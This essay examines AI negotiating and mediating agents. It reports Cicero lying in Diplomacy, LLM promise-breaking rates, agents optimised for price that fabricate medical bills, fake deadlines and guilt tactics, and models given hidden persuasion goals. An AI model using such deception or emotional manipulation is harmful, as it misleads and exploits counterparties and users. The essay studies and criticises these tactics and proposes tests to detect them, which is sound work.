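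In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reject Meta's description of Cicero as "largely honest and helpful." In one game, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Another time, a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

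In a question-and-answer thread by MetaAI_Official, Goff said that Cicero "lied" only by accident, because each message matched its plan when sent and the plan changed later. That may explain many broken promises, but it doesn't fit the North Sea case well, because the agreement with Germany came before the promise to England. Cicero's design suggests another explanation. Its planner chose orders only for the current turn, and a model that imitated people supplied the orders for later turns. Cicero could therefore have promised to defend England in the future because a human player would typically say that at that point, without having planned to do it.

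The two sides also define deception differently. Goff considers what Cicero planned when it sent a message. Park and colleagues call a system deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth, whether or not it has intentions. The second definition is more useful for someone who relies on an AI negotiator's promises, because an unreliable promise does the same damage even if the system didn't intend to deceive.

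In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 more games and told the human players that some opponents were AI. Cicero won 20 of them. People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But software that compared messages with orders flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. About half of these flags were false alarms, so this comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the players' belief that Cicero lied more.

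Human players admitted to 273 lies to Cicero and 45 to other people. They also sent Cicero more than twice as many messages, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference, but they still lied in about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2.0% of those to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players lied to Cicero more because they believed it held no grudges. If they are right, the even temper that Goff admired gave players less reason to be honest with Cicero, because they didn't expect it to retaliate.

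Cicero's conversation may not have contributed much to its victories. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play one another with restricted messages or none, the best form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centers, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Against people, Cicero's attempts at persuasion succeeded 10.9% of the time, about half the rate of people persuading each other. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, called what Cicero said over a game "garbage" that didn't reflect what it was doing. That seems too strong, since experts who checked a sample of its messages for Bakhtin and colleagues found 93% consistent with its plan even before filtering. But Cicero's record does not show that its way of handling other people's feelings won it games.

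### Language models as allies

Cicero took years of specialized work, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) shows that general-purpose language models can now play with only a written description of the board. To measure reliability, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o pick out the promises in a model's messages and another check them against that model's next orders. Average betrayal rates over eight games per model ranged from 35.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Moonshot's Kimi K2, and rates varied considerably by type of promise.

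| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models broke the promises that most limited their freedom. Some of these betrayals may have been mistakes, since a model could break a promise by writing an order incorrectly. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and support orders were especially error-prone. An ally left without support might feel as wronged by a mistake as by a deliberate betrayal, at least until it learned the reason.

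The models also rated their relationship with every other power after each round of talks, from −2 for an enemy to 2 for an ally. Ratings generally fell as a power's army grew, but OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbors even when it was strong. The researchers wondered whether friendship kept it from taking its allies' territory. In games without talk, o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, but with talk its lead was only 0.65 and could easily have been chance. The scale measures grievance poorly because it can't distinguish a neighbor who fears a large army from one who resents a broken promise.

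In another experiment, Turkey began with every other power as its enemy and had one round of talks to win them over. The model playing Turkey was told to use a particular method, such as reason, a lie or a sincere apology. Apologies and lies both worked better than reason or appeals to fairness and empathy. The general instructions described the other powers as bent on Turkey's destruction and mentioned nothing Turkey should apologize for, so the "sincere" apology was just another persuasion technique. The only model tested as a target was Mistral Small.

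Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label messages from human games for eight tactics. Players who built rapport in a given year tended to gain more supply centers that year (a correlation of .20), and so did players who apologized (.18). But the apologies may not have caused the gains, since players may apologize because they have just seized an ally's territory.

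Li and colleagues then had three fairly small models write the next message in 1,000 human negotiations. All three fell short of people in offering reassurance and sharing personal thoughts. Further training on 18,420 human messages brought the models closer to people, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies. Those messages came only from phases in which the player gained territory, so the models learned from how people write when they are winning, which may include messages sent just before a betrayal. The researchers didn't test whether the retrained models played better.

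Newer models can keep their word more often than people do and still send deceptive messages. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 40 people played a simplified version of the war game Risk, each against three AI opponents. People kept 65.4% of their agreements. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing from the same starting positions against other AI agents, kept 77.7%. Judging by its private reasoning, it still sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations. When the researchers told a mixed group of AI agents to deceive where necessary, the agents' win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%.

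In one of these games, the AI playing Yellow pretended to forgive Blue for a betrayal, rebuilt the alliance, used Blue's support, and betrayed Blue on the turn that won the game. Pretending to forgive was useful to Yellow until it had enough territory, whereas a person might put aside a grievance because an ally had made amends or because the friendship mattered more.

### What winning a game can't show

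A player deciding whether to betray an ally can compare the immediate gain with the likely retaliation. Suppose a betrayal captures one supply center now but has a 40% chance of starting a feud in which the player loses half a center on each later turn. The expected loss is 0.2 centers a turn, so the player can expect a net gain if fewer than five turns remain. On the last turn, the player loses nothing by betraying the ally, who may be just as angry but can no longer retaliate.

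Most of life has no last turn of this kind. The jersey buyer and seller keep their reputations after the refund, and countries remain neighbors after a war. Cicero's league also hid players' usernames during games, which made it harder to carry grudges between games. Players accept betrayal as part of Diplomacy, so a victim may not consider it a wrong.

Longer games with public reputations would fix some of this. They could show whether an agent that respects other people's honor wins more often, which would be useful to a maker following the second policy, in which feelings matter as a means to a settlement. They couldn't show whether honor should count for its own sake, or which scoring rule a user should want, because the game's designer decides what earns points. A player who gives up a center to avenge a betrayal has made a mistake if only territory earns points, but the same move may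 be excellent play if revenge earns points too.

In *AI at Meta presents Cicero*, Meta AI nonetheless hopes that similar technology will one day negotiate on people's behalf. Jonathan Gratch, who later worked on the jersey experiments, told the USC Institute for Creative Technologies in *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022) that such agents would need guardrails so that people know they are dealing with an AI and it doesn't lie to them. These conditions would rule out some of what Cicero did in the league.

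### Honor between states

Governments often say they are fighting for honor or respect. In *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (2014), Dafoe, Renshon and Huth review research on such claims. A reputation for resolve is what others believe about a state's willingness to stand firm, while status is its rank among other states. A state that others respect or fear may get its way without fighting, but leaders may also value reputation and status for their own sake. The review describes these motives as hard to separate, partly because the evidence consists mostly of beliefs and leaders have reasons to misrepresent theirs.

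The political scientist Barry O'Neill used game theory to study honor, insults and apologies between states in *Honor, Symbols, and War* (1999). Honor can work like collateral in this kind of analysis. A leader who publicly promises to defend an ally stakes honor on doing so, and others believe the promise because breaking it would be humiliating. This makes honor useful even to someone who cares only about territory. But each public statement also makes backing down more humiliating, and two leaders who have staked their honor may fight over something neither much wants.

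Some evidence suggests that personal concern for honor affects how leaders behave. *Honor and War* (Dafoe and Caughey, 2016) compared American presidents raised in the South, where researchers have described a culture of honor, with other presidents. International disputes under the Southerners were about twice as likely to involve the use of force, lasted about twice as long, and were three times as likely to end in an American victory. There have been few Southern presidents, and they may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to honor. If honor does explain the results, attention to it may not always promote peace, since it may also make a country more willing to fight.

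### The missiles in Turkey

The Cuban missile crisis shows how much the appearance of a concession can matter. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. On October 27, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in return.

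Removing the Jupiter missiles from Turkey would have been a small military sacrifice for the United States. There were only 15, they were vulnerable to attack, and submarines could take over their role. But giving them up publicly would have looked like surrendering an ally's defenses under threat. It could have embarrassed Kennedy at home and made other allies doubt American promises. Turkey's government valued the missiles as a sign of American commitment.

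That evening, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He said the missiles in Turkey would be gone within a few months, but the Soviets must not make this part of the deal public. In public, the United States promised only not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles. When the Soviets tried to put the Turkish part of the deal in a letter, Robert Kennedy returned the letter. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey were gone by the following April, and American officials denied the trade for decades.

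A planner like Cicero's, which scores only the position of the pieces, would rate the public and secret trades equally unless it predicted different later moves, because the same 15 missiles leave Turkey in both. Kennedy found the secret trade acceptable and the public one dangerous. The case can't prove that he valued honor for its own sake, because losing face could also have meant losing votes and allies. But it shows that a negotiator who listed only the missiles would have missed secrecy, the term that made agreement possible.

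Secrecy let Kennedy save face at Khrushchev's expense. Khrushchev had won a real concession but couldn't tell anyone, so he appeared to have simply retreated, and the colleagues who removed him from power in 1964 held Cuba against him. Fidel Castro, whom nobody had consulted, was furious. The secret misled the public, who could conclude that firmness alone had worked. An AI mediator could properly carry a confidential offer like Robert Kennedy's. But helping to deny the trade afterward would be lying, and the mediator's maker would have to decide in advance whether to allow it.

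### What diplomats ask of AI

Diplomats have so far used AI mostly to gather opinions and prepare for negotiations. In 2020, the United Nations mission in Libya used software from the company Remesh to question about a thousand Libyans online at once and group their answers. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies built Strategic Headwinds, a program meant to help Western officials negotiate an end to the war in Ukraine. They trained a language model on hundreds of peace treaties and news articles about each side's position. Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian envoy in the talks over Ukraine, has said he uses AI to prepare for them.

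These tools have different goals. The Libyan consultation was meant to produce an accurate account of what people thought. Strategic Headwinds looks for areas of agreement that could lead to a ceasefire, so it succeeds if the parties accept the terms. A tool that prepares one side's envoy works for that side and answers whatever the envoy asks. If the envoy asks which terms the other government is most likely to sign, national humiliation matters only when it might prevent a signature. It matters more if the envoy asks which terms both countries could live with in ten years, because humiliation could start the next war. Even then, the tool considers humiliation only to predict what the countries will do, as Cicero did with England's distrust.

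An envoy who wants honor to count for more has to say so in the request. The tool could assess each proposed clause separately for what it transfers, what it acknowledges, and how each government would have to explain it at home. Officials could then decide how much a public recognition or a quiet withdrawal is worth, instead of receiving a single score that already includes that judgment. The tool should also flag its answers about face as uncertain, because a model trained on published treaties learns from the concessions that governments were willing to publish. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, for example, the United States kept secret its promise to remove its missiles from Turkey.

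## Emotional tactics and the line at manipulation

An envoy who uses an AI tool to learn which slight would stop another government from signing can also use it to choose which slight to threaten. Similarly, once the seller's agent has estimated how upset the jersey buyer is about the spoiled present, it can have the seller acknowledge the mistake, or it can point out that every extra day of arguing is another day the nephew goes without a present. Both messages depend on the same estimate, so improving it makes the agent better at both. Which one the agent sends depends largely on what its maker rewards.

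### Real and faked anger between people

Expressing anger can help a negotiator. In an experiment that van Kleef (2004) reports in *Emotion in social conflict*, 128 students in Amsterdam each played a seller of mobile phones, bargaining by computer over the price, the warranty and the service contract. They thought the buyer was another student, but a program made the same series of offers to everyone. After the first, third and fifth rounds, the students read a note in which the buyer supposedly revealed its next offer and the reason for it. Some notes included a line such as "this offer makes me really angry," others expressed happiness, and a third version mentioned no emotion.

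Students facing the angry buyer demanded an average of 490 points out of a possible 760, compared with 540 for the unemotional buyer and 553 for the happy one. They also liked the angry buyer least and came away angrier themselves. In a second experiment, published with the first in *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004), van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead traced the concessions to what they call tracking, in which people took anger as a sign that the buyer was close to the worst deal it would accept. If anger works this way, a negotiator who fakes it gives the other side false evidence about that limit.

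The students believed the buyer didn't know they could read the notes, so the anger looked sincere. Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) point out that participants in studies like this could not reach an impasse, although real negotiations often end in one. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, cite Sinaceur and Tiedens's finding that anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. Harinck and van Kleef (2012) found that anger helped in conflicts over interests but provoked retaliation in conflicts over values. The jersey seller has no other buyer to settle with, so anger should be effective, but the seller also thinks the quarrel is about honesty, so it should backfire.

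In *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013), Côté, Hideg and van Kleef compared the effects of faked and real anger. In one experiment, participants watched a video of a potential buyer for a car. According to Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool*, those who saw faked anger asked for more money than those who saw a neutral buyer, while those who saw real anger asked for the least. The researchers attributed the higher demands to lost trust and the lower ones to an impression that the buyer was tough.

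Faked anger can also do damage after the deal. In the four studies in *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation*, faking anger gained negotiators little, caused real anger in the other side, and reduced each side's trust in the other. These effects matter when the parties still have to carry out their agreement. A seller who gave in to faked anger may delay the refund and post another review.

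Faking anger may not hurt an AI agent's user in the same way, because participants in the car experiment could see a face. Typed anger has no strained expression to give it away, and van Kleef's students made concessions in response to angry lines shown to them by a computer. Software may therefore get the benefits of real anger by faking it.

### What a reward for price encourages

Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, used software to search for the sequences of emotions that worked best for buyer agents in negotiations. The agents started with random sequences drawn from seven emotional states, including anger, sadness, happiness and a neutral state. At each turn, the agent's language model was instructed to feel the next emotion in the sequence. The software kept and recombined the sequences that scored best. A buyer that made no deal scored zero. Otherwise, its score rose with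 the money it saved and fell with the number of turns it took. Whether the buyer's messages were true did not affect its score.

After one round of selection, buyers saved an average of 11.4% and reached a deal 90% of the time. After five rounds, they saved 41.7% and every negotiation ended in a deal. The buyers and sellers ran on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, in every pairing. Sellers running on GPT-5-mini conceded to constant anger and disgust, while DeepSeek's were more susceptible to sadness and fear. Gemini's sellers barely responded to any fixed emotion but still conceded more to the evolved sequences of emotions. An agent could therefore choose which emotions to express based on the model it faces as well as the person.

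Sellers in these negotiations pressured buyers by warning that the price would go up unless they committed within five rounds, and made false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it. Long and colleagues say the sellers learned these tactics through EvoEmo, but this is hard to reconcile with their design, because the software evolved only the buyers' emotions and the sellers received no emotional instructions. The sellers may have been reacting to the buyers, or reproducing sales talk from their training data. The second possibility is more worrying, because it would mean that asking a model to sell something was enough to produce these tactics.

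The buyers also made things up. In one transcript, a buyer agent haggling over a $3,000 car claims it has only $2,000 left after medical bills. Later it adds that paying $2,500 would leave it with nothing for groceries. Its instructions set a target price of $2,700, and it got the car for $2,500.

Long and colleagues convincingly explain why a price reward leads to this. The reward depends only on the result, so it favors any method that improves the result. The training data already includes plenty of manipulative tactics, from sales manuals and fiction, so the model doesn't have to invent them. In a long conversation, it can also try mild pressure, see whether the other side gives way, and then push harder.

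*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (Jeon, Suh and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when older models were assigned personalities and haggled over 1,737 rounds. Sellers told to be competitive or cunning sold above the midpoint price about 65% of the time, while altruistic and cooperative sellers did so about 15% of the time. Buyers told to exaggerate their neediness paid less than the midpoint in 61% of rounds, compared with 48% for buyers with no assigned personality.

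In one dialogue, a seller whose costs were 40 begged for 50, saying it would otherwise default on its loans. In its private reasoning, the buyer at first dismissed the begging as a tactic. By the end it wrote, "Their emotional state suggests this is truly their bottom line," and it paid 50. Van Kleef's students drew the same inference from anger.

A reward for settlements creates a similar problem for mediators. Suppose that 40% of buyers accept $20 when the mediator explains the offer plainly, and 55% accept when the mediator first makes them feel petty for holding out. A mediator that earns one point per settlement will learn to shame people. Its maker could subtract F points whenever a checker catches the tactic. If the checker catches a share q of cases, the penalty works only if

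qF > 0.55 − 0.40

With q = 0.3, F must exceed half a point. That is easy to set, but the mediator will still do best by using kinds of shaming the checker can't recognize.

Models can also underuse honest ways of dealing with feelings. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate a house sale that people had negotiated in an earlier study. People relied mainly on active listening and empathetic questions in 30% of their negotiations, but each model did so in less than 5%. o4-mini invented an alternative to the deal, such as a nonexistent offer, in 7% of its negotiations and GPT-4.1-nano did so in 5%, compared with 3% for people.

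With 100 negotiations per model, the gap between 7% and 3% could be due to chance. The shortage of questions is much clearer and may matter more, because an agent that doesn't ask what upset the other side has to guess what to acknowledge.

### What happened to angry and happy buyers

In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) measured the effect of each emotion separately. They gave a buyer agent and a seller agent one of six emotional states each, for 36 combinations, and had them haggle over 350 products ranging from groceries to real estate. With five models, two budgets and three repetitions, this came to 378,000 negotiations. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same model always played both sides.

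| Buyer's assigned emotion | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average discount from retail price | Average length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.91% | 10.1% | 13.6 |
| None | 15.33% | 8.6% | 10.6 |
| Surprise | 13.09% | 8.0% | 12.7 |
| Sadness | 6.35% | 10.0% | 11.8 |
| Fear | 3.52% | 17.4% | 13.9 |
| Anger | 0.39% | About 0% | 6.1 |

The deal rates are low partly because half the negotiations had no price that both sides could accept. In the low-budget condition, the buyer could spend at most 80% of the wholesale cost, while the seller couldn't sell below wholesale cost. If the agents had always obeyed these limits, happy buyers would have closed about 58% of the possible deals, and angry buyers about 0.8%. These figures are approximate because a few agents broke the limits.

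Fearful buyers got the largest discounts when they reached a deal. But if failed negotiations count as zero savings, fearful buyers saved an average of about 0.6% of the retail price per attempt, while happy buyers saved about 2.9%. The larger discounts are therefore a poor reason to have an agent act frightened.

On average, sellers cut their prices faster for angry buyers than for any others, though these negotiations were also much shorter. Yet 87% of them ended in rejection, and it was the angry buyers, not the sellers, who walked away. The experiment is consistent with van Kleef's finding that anger draws concessions, but the angry agents almost never accepted them. These agents were instructed to respond firmly, but that doesn't fully explain the results, which were similar when the instructions only named the emotion.

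As with the emotional prompts in the Ultimatum Game, the practical risk is that an agent picks up its user's mood. In this case, it could extract a good offer and then turn it down.

### When a person is on the other side

People may react differently to software than to other people. Earlier laboratory work found that displays of anger and happiness affected people much as they do between humans, even when people knew they were negotiating with a computer. But Vaccaro and Curhan describe the evidence as mixed on whether people respond to an AI's warmth or dominance as they would to a person's.

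*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives reason not to rely on simulations to predict how people will respond to emotional tactics. It compared simulated users with real ones in several scenarios, including a hiring negotiation, and the two groups often reacted differently. In a scenario about protecting a public image, making the AI warmer improved a language model's ratings of the conversation, but real users rated the warmer AI as less truthful. A company that tuned its agent's sympathy on simulated customers could end up with an agent that real customers distrust.

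In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), people divided 100 points with either another person or a GPT-based agent, taking turns to make up to three offers. The experiment varied who benefited from the AI's earnings, but not emotion. As in the earlier experiments, people offered the AI less than a person, but they were more willing to accept its unfair offers when its earnings might go to another participant. An agent can therefore gain by mentioning the human it represents. If the jersey seller really is a small shopkeeper, the agent does nothing wrong by saying so, but a large retailer's agent that invented a struggling shopkeeper would be using a lie to exploit the buyer's sympathy.

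An agent can also read a person's emotions instead of displaying its own. In *An Adaptive Emotion-Aware Strategy for Human-Agent Negotiation*, 28 people bargained with a humanoid robot that adjusted its offers to their facial expressions. The robot scored higher than a version without this ability, and participants were no less satisfied. Joint results also improved, so the robot's gain did not necessarily come at the participants' expense.

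*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of manipulation so far, though it didn't involve bargaining. In it, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some read information cards, and others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them of one side. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative cues such as guilt, fear and false urgency. They gave the other version no instructions to manipulate and told it not to deceive anyone.

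In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Yet the two versions were about equally persuasive, and both were more persuasive than the cards. Across the experiments, the frequency of such cues didn't consistently predict whether people changed their minds. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes a similar result from an experiment on financial and emotional decisions. An AI given only a hidden incentive steered people toward harmful options almost as well as one also given explicit psychological strategies.

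Companies have good reason to screen their agents' messages for guilt trips and fake deadlines, but these findings suggest that an agent with the wrong goal can do much of the same damage in unobjectionable language.

### Existing rules

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, as well as the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the prohibition applies only when the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Talking a buyer out of $55 probably doesn't cause that much harm. The vulnerabilities covered come from age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation, so grief or wounded pride probably wouldn't count.

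Akbulut and colleagues use a broader standard in their tests, treating manipulation as harmful in itself because it bypasses a person's reasoning, even if the person ends up no worse off. They also note that small individual losses may add up to a large one for society, which is a realistic worry about software that handles millions of refunds.

Article 5 also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as faces and voices, so the ban would not cover an AI mediator that scored anger in typed messages, as in the jersey experiments. It could cover one that analyzed employees' voices during a workplace dispute. European consumer law provides some of the missing protection by prohibiting traders from misleading consumers or pressuring them aggressively, but this restrains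 only the jersey seller's agent, not the buyer's.

Professional rules set a higher standard for mediators than for negotiators. The American Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators (revised 2005) say that self-determination requires free and informed choices, and they tell mediators not to undermine it to raise settlement rates. An AI mediator trained to maximize settlements would be pursuing a goal that the standards treat as an improper motive. But the standards were written for people, and they don't bind a software company unless a court or mediation service requires it to follow them.

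Lawyers who negotiate have more freedom. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid them to make false statements of material fact to the other side, but don't ordinarily treat statements about what a client would accept as statements of material fact. A lawyer may therefore bluff about a client's minimum. Faked anger seems different, though it arguably misrepresents a limit too. Experienced negotiators expect each other to overstate their demands, but people seem to take anger as sincere and resent learning that it was faked.

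AI developers have begun to publish rules too. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI mention manipulation or related concepts in documents about their models. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models is specific enough to apply to bargaining. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, and permits appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. It treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. It also says Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. Such rules are evidence of what a company wants from its models, but only testing can show whether an agent still follows them when its user is pressing for a better price.

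### Telling acknowledgment from manipulation

The same words can acknowledge a grievance or exploit it, so a filter for bad phrases isn't enough to catch manipulation. It helps more to ask whether the message is true, whether the sender would be willing to tell the recipient why it sent the message, whether the recipient would still accept being influenced this way if they knew everything, and whose interest the message serves.

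A requirement to be truthful rules out invented medical bills and imaginary rival buyers, but it also has to cover what a message implies, because true statements can mislead. "Several people have asked about this item" is misleading if they all asked last year.

Asking whether a tactic could be disclosed catches more manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone toward an objective hidden from them, and tests an interface that reveals the tactics in use. Taken too literally, though, a disclosure test would forbid ordinary bargaining, because no negotiator has to reveal the user's minimum. The sender should be willing to explain how the message is meant to work on the recipient, but need not disclose every private fact. A negotiator could explain conveying an apology by saying, "I told you the seller was sorry because it's true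 and I thought you'd want to know," whereas explaining a fake deadline would defeat it. But some pressure still works after it has been explained, because people can feel guilty even when they know someone is trying to make them feel that way.

Checking whether people later endorse how they were influenced helps with those cases, but endorsement is hard to measure. People who got a bad deal may resent a fair conversation, and people who were fooled may be delighted, as the fruit experiment suggested. A company would have to show people afterward what its agent knew and why it wrote what it did, then ask whether they accept the influence, separately from whether they accept the price. Doing this for a sample of disputes would be awkward and expensive, but it would reveal more than a satisfaction score.

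A negotiator's job is to help its user, so it shouldn't be faulted merely for serving the user's interests. Whose interests a message serves matters more for a mediator, which has no side to help. A mediator's message needs a good justification if it mainly benefits one party or the company that gets paid per settlement.

### Four messages in the jersey dispute

Suppose the seller checks the order, finds that the warehouse packed the wrong shirt, and authorizes this message: "You ordered a Bryant jersey for your nephew and got another player's. The seller is sorry and offers $50." The message passes all four tests. It might lead the buyer to accept less money, and the seller's agent may know that, but it also gives the buyer a truthful admission they may value. If the seller had never expressed regret, the same words would fail the first test.

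The second message comes from the buyer's agent: "My client is furious and won't take a cent less than $75." The buyer is only mildly annoyed and has told the agent that $50 would be enough. Lawyers' rules tolerate bluffs like the claim about $75. The claim about fury is false evidence meant to make that bluff believable, and it would stop working if the agent explained it to the seller. The agent can instead write "My client is asking for the full $75," which is true and still a firm opening demand.

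In the third message, the buyer's agent writes, "The jersey was for a nephew who is terminally ill, and he may not have long." The statement is true and upsetting, and it is relevant because it explains the buyer's anger and the need for a quick answer. Mentioning it once is fair, but the agent should first get the buyer's permission to reveal a relative's illness.

Bringing up the nephew after every counteroffer is different from mentioning him once. By the third time, the seller has learned nothing new, and the honest explanation for repeating it would be that the guilt seemed to be raising the offers. A seller might well approve of being told about the nephew but object to being pressured this way. A filter that checked each message separately would let all three through.

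The hardest case is a mediator's message in which every word is true: "You've put up with a lot, and nobody could blame you for wanting this to be over. The seller's $20 offer is still open." The buyer originally wanted a full refund and an apology, and has been arguing for two hours. The mediator's software chose this moment because it predicted that the buyer was now too worn out to refuse.

A defender of the mediator could reply that good mediators always pay attention to timing. They hold back an offer while someone is shouting, and nobody calls that manipulation. The objection is serious because a mediator that waits until people are calm enough to think might send the same sentence, within minutes, as one that waits until they are too tired to think, and a reader couldn't tell the two apart from the transcript.

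Whether the timing is manipulative depends on the reason for it. A mediator could comfortably tell the buyer "I waited until you'd calmed down," but not "I waited until you'd stopped being able to argue." Buyers would probably disagree about whether they endorsed the second kind of waiting afterward, since some do want the dispute to be over. But it immediately benefits the seller, who keeps $55, and possibly a company that counts settlements. It is manipulative for a mediator that is supposed to protect the buyer's free and informed choice.

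A company can check which kind of timing its software has learned. It could send the same offer to some buyers at the moment the software picks and to others at a random moment, then let everyone cancel the next day. If 50 of every 100 buyers accept at the chosen moment and 45 of them still want the deal the next day, the timing has done little harm. If only 20 still want it, and buyers in the other group rarely cancel, the software has learned to pick moments when people are most vulnerable.

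The mediator could still express sympathy, but earlier and apart from any offer. It could then leave the buyer free to refuse the $20 by saying, "This doesn't include the apology you asked for, and you don't have to decide tonight." Some settlements will fall through as a result. The seller may also withdraw the offer, and the mediator should warn the buyer if that is likely. A buyer who still prefers to take the $20 that night can do so.

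The verdict would be less clear if the seller's agent had sent the message. That agent has no duty to get the buyer a better deal, and most people would tolerate a human shopkeeper who noticed a customer getting tired and made a final offer. But an agent, unlike a shopkeeper, doesn't get tired, so it can drag out an argument with every customer until they give up, at almost no cost to the seller. At a minimum, its maker should forbid it to prolong a dispute to wear customers down, and should give customers a day to reconsider anything they accept.

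## Which grievances deserve weight

An agent can be honest and still help its user do something cruel. Suppose the jersey buyer wants the seller to post a video of himself apologizing on his knees. The buyer's agent could pass on that demand without lying, hiding its purpose or wearing anyone down, so tests for manipulation might not stop it. The agent's maker still has to decide whether a wish like that deserves any weight.

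### Why resentment can be reasonable

The simplest argument for counting a grievance is that the dispute belongs to the user. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi calls the underlying principle preference autonomy, meaning that a person's own wants and preferences are the only ultimate test of what is good for them. If a buyer would rather have an apology than another $20, an agent has no authority to correct them.

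If respect for autonomy is the only reason to weigh a grievance, the grievance has the same status as a taste for blue cars. Philosophers who write about resentment usually think it is more than a taste, because it responds to something another person did. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, imagines someone treading on his hand. It may hurt as much if the person was trying to help him as if they acted out of contempt, but he would resent it only in the second case. The jersey buyer loses $75 whether the warehouse made a mistake or the seller knowingly sent the wrong shirt, but the buyer's grievance is very different in each case.

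Facts can show that resentment is misplaced. Strawson points out that excuses such as "he didn't know" or "they left him no alternative" remove the reason for resenting an injury while still treating the person as responsible. An agent can therefore find out, for example, whether a seller knew about the problem, as well as record how angry its user is.

Jeffrie Murphy, who wrote *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988) with Jean Hampton, described moral injuries as messages, such as "I count but you do not." In *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness*, Hieronymi (2001) similarly argues that an unacknowledged past wrong amounts to a standing claim that the victim can be treated this way. Resentment is a protest against that claim. An apology, restitution or punishment can mark the act as wrong, after which the victim may no longer need to protest. This would explain why a full refund "without admission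 of fault" can leave a buyer dissatisfied, since it returns the money without withdrawing the claim.

Some philosophers think people should try not to feel resentment at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* links Martha Nussbaum to the criticism that it is vindictive, transactional and self-righteous. Even if she is right, the buyer's claim may outlast the anger. Someone who has calmed down completely can still want the word "fraud" taken off the internet because it's false.

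Strawson's essay also contains an argument against using grievances only as a means to a settlement. He distinguishes ordinary involvement with other people from what he calls the objective attitude, in which we see someone as a thing to manage, handle, cure or train. He writes that we can negotiate with a person we see this way, but we can't reason with them. A mediator is managing the buyer in this sense if it responds to "you changed the listing" only by choosing words likely to lower the buyer's anger score.

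Strawson accepts that people sometimes need this detachment, to escape strain or to help them set policy, and a mediator in a shouting match certainly does. It may also be the only attitude software can have, since software probably doesn't resent anyone. But an AI mediator can still put the accusation to the seller, who can answer it.

### Harsanyi's exclusion

Harsanyi defended preference autonomy, but he didn't want to count every preference. In his utilitarian theory, the right moral rules maximize social utility, which depends on how well everyone's preferences are satisfied. Suppose the buyer would gain 30 points of utility from watching the seller kneel and the seller would lose 20. If every preference counted, total utility would rise by 10, so the seller should kneel. If enough strangers also enjoyed a video of it, the same calculation would justify almost any humiliation.

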